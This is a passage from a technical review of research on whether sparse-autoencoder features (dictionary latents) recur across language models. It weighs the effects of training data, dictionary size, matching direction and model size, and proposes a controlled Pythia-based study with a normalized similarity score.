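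The effect of the dictionary's training text is harder to isolate. Lan and colleagues compared dictionaries they trained on RedPajama with ready-made ones trained on the Pile, all for Pythia-70m. The two sets were similar in layers 1, 3 and 5 but had almost nothing in common in layers 2 and 4. Only 4.6% of latent pairs passed the filters. However, the ready-made dictionaries were also trained on far more text, in longer passages, and allowed 16 active latents per token rather than 32.

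Lan and colleagues' comparison of RedPajama with OpenWebText is fairer, because both dictionaries were trained on 100 million tokens. Again, some layers were similar and others were not. They were premature in taking this as a sign that dictionaries depend heavily on their data, because their RedPajama dictionaries matched poorly even when trained on the same text with only the random seed changed.

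In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tested how much latents depend on the training text, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on a large collection of texts and on four subsets of it. Two subsets separated the datasets built from Wikipedia from the rest, and the other two came from a random split. Between 26% and 59% of decoder directions had a one-to-one partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in a dictionary trained on different data. For principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation, the share was at most 15% and usually about 1%. Latents therefore depend much less on the choice of text than principal components do.

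Peng and colleagues also offer a theory of which latents should recur. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that a text contains only a few of them at a time. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ appears. If we rank the features from most to least common, so that $p_{(j)}$ is the share for the feature ranked $j$, the total for all those beyond rank $m$ is

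$$T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)} .$$

They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. Two dictionaries for the same model should therefore share at least the features that are common enough in both training texts. A feature for chess openings might pass the threshold in an encyclopedia but not in a collection of medical papers. It would then be missing from the medical dictionary even though the model represents it.

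Consistent with the theory, features that were common in both texts were more likely to have a match. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on the number of matches, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge is loose. If the $j$-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to $1/j^2$, the bound grows as $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. For 16,384 latents, that is 128 (up to a constant), while the experiments found at least 4,200 matches. To attribute the unmatched latents to the data, researchers would also have to compare how many there are with how many go unmatched when only the seed changes.

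### The language model's own training text

The effect of the model's own training text has the least direct evidence of the three. The four families that Ognev and colleagues compared differed in tokenizer and design as well as training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data. *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes a better experiment, which would train models with identical architectures and budgets, each on a single language, and then match their latents by activation correlation. Latents that recurred across these models could not come from shared training sentences. The abstract gives no results.

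One difficulty with this design is that activation correlation requires both models to read the same text. A model trained only on Finnish is far outside its training data when it reads English. If each model instead reads a translation in its own language, the tokens no longer line up, and the researchers would have to compare activations over whole sentences or passages.

There is indirect evidence that the amount of training text matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes that a model with parameters $\theta$ represents an input $X$ as

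$$f_\theta(X) = A_\theta\,\big(Z(X) \odot M_\theta(X)\big) + \eta_\theta(X),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list $Z(X)$ records which attributes the input has and is the same for every model. The attributes' strengths $M_\theta$, their directions $A_\theta$ and the noise $\eta_\theta$ vary between models. A model that has seen few examples of a word should represent it with more noise, so two models should agree less about rare words. The researchers found this pattern when they compared language models with text embedding models on common English words. The trend was consistent with noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so that a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. Another of their experiments suggests that two models agree more when both have trained on more data.

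Rare words made less difference in SharedSAE. On rare content words, the four models still selected about 90% as many latents in common as usual. Joint training may have reduced the effect, and all four models had probably seen even the rare words in educational web pages many times.

### Matching from small to large and from large to small

Suppose a small model represents 100 features, a large one represents 200, and they have 80 in common. Then 80% of the small model's features have a counterpart in the large model, but only 40% of the large model's features have one in the small model. A graph of similarity against size would look very different depending on which percentage researchers plotted.

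Dictionary size also affects how similar two models appear. Peng and colleagues found that about 73% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents for Google's gemini-embedding-2 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 latents. But at most about 3% of the largest dictionary's latents could have a one-to-one partner in the smallest, because it has only 4,096. Giving a larger model a larger dictionary can therefore create an apparent difference between models, while giving both models the same number of latents may force the larger model's dictionary to leave out more of its features.

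Similarity scores can depend on the direction of matching even when the models are the same size. Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the same one-layer model. Before filtering, the SVCCA score was 0.73 when several latents in the first dictionary could share a partner in the second, and 0.80 in the other direction. The difference disappeared after filtering. For models of different sizes, they mostly matched from the smaller model to the larger and report similar results in reverse.

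Lan and colleagues varied the dictionary sizes when comparing Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, first pairing a dictionary of 16,000 latents with one of 24,000, then one of 32,000 with one of 49,000. They saw no clear trend. But they had trained these dictionaries on too little text, so they could easily have missed an effect of dictionary size.

### Whether larger models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if their architectures and training data differ. If this is right, two large models from different companies could be more similar than two small ones.

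Whether similarity appears to grow with model size depends on how researchers measure it. Gröger and colleagues showed that wider models can get higher scores by chance, and that deeper models can score higher because there are more pairs of layers from which to pick the best. Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m have 72 pairs of layers, while Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have 1,092. Suppose two small models score 0.40 where shuffled data score 0.20, and two large models score 0.55 where shuffled data score 0.35. The large models' raw score is 0.15 higher, but the margin over chance is 0.20 for both pairs.

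After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, agreement on nearest neighbours still grew with model size, while the growth in CKA and SVCCA largely disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the distances to those neighbours did not converge in the same way. Two large models might therefore be more likely than two small ones to both place "violin" near "cello", but the distance between the words could still differ from one model to the other.

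*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges such criteria in a lattice, ordered by what each one requires. Neighbour overlap is near the bottom, while the full Platonic hypothesis claims agreement at the top. Very different spaces can have the same nearest neighbours, so growing overlap is weak support for the full hypothesis. Ognev and colleagues also cite *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the extent of convergence is disputed. That paper examines convergence between different kinds of data.

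These studies mostly compare whole activations, so they don't show directly whether sparse features converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* found that sparse features typically align better across models than the activations they come from, and its formula suggests a reason for the mixed results on convergence. If all models represent the same attributes but with different strengths and directions, inputs that share many attributes will be neighbours in every good model, but the exact distances between them will vary. The better alignment of sparse features is not evidence that alignment grows with size, because it comes from comparing two descriptions of the same models.

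Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison of latents on models with 2.8 billion parameters and included a same-model baseline, which allows a rough test of convergence. For the small models, the average best match was 0.081 below the baseline in a second Pythia and 0.125 below it in Mamba. For the larger models, the gaps were 0.031 and 0.086. This narrowing is consistent with convergence, and the baseline makes it unlikely that better dictionaries fully explain it. Still, two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The models in each comparison were also about the same size, so the result doesn't show how similar a small model's latents are to a large one's.

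### A controlled design

The Pythia models would suit a study of how size affects similarity, since they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. Existing work on several Pythia sizes has mostly had other aims. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows how features develop during training, using dictionaries for four layers each of the 160M and 410M models. Lim and colleagues used the 70M and 410M models to test whether they could predict which latents recur across seeds. Neither study measures how similarity changes with the difference in size.

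A study that did would need to change one thing at a time:

1. For size, compare every pair in a series of models that share their training text and tokenizer. For data, keep the architecture and the number of training tokens fixed, and train models on collections that overlap by 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%.
2. Train all the dictionaries with the same method, text and number of tokens, and with at least two seeds per model. Repeat the experiment with equal numbers of latents and with numbers in proportion to model width, because neither choice is neutral.
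3. Choose layers at fixed relative depths before seeing any scores, or apply the same search to shuffled data.
4. Match latents in both directions on text that neither the models nor the dictionaries have seen, and report how many latents find a partner as well as how closely the partners agree.
5. Include models of the same size and data that differ only in their training seed, and models with random weights.

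The scores then need a common scale. Let $m_{AB}$ be the average best match between models A and B, and let $m_{AA'}$ and $m_{BB'}$ be the averages between two dictionaries for each model on its own. If $c$ is the average with random dictionaries, one simple measure is

$$S_{AB} = \frac{m_{AB} - c}{\tfrac{1}{2}(m_{AA'} + m_{BB'}) - c}.$$

An $S$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and an $S$ of 1 means that the models agree as well as two dictionaries for the same model. For the small models that Wang and colleagues tested, $S$ is about 0.80 for Pythia and Mamba and about 0.87 for two Pythia models with different seeds, taking 0.196 for chance and using only Pythia's baseline. A real effect of size would have to lower $S$ below the level that a change of seed alone produces.

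Matching latents in both directions, from the small model to the large one and back, would also show how features change with model size. If almost all of the small model's latents had a match in increasingly large models, while the share of the large model's latents with a match fell, then larger models would be keeping the small model's features and adding new ones. If both shares fell, larger models would be replacing some of the small model's features.
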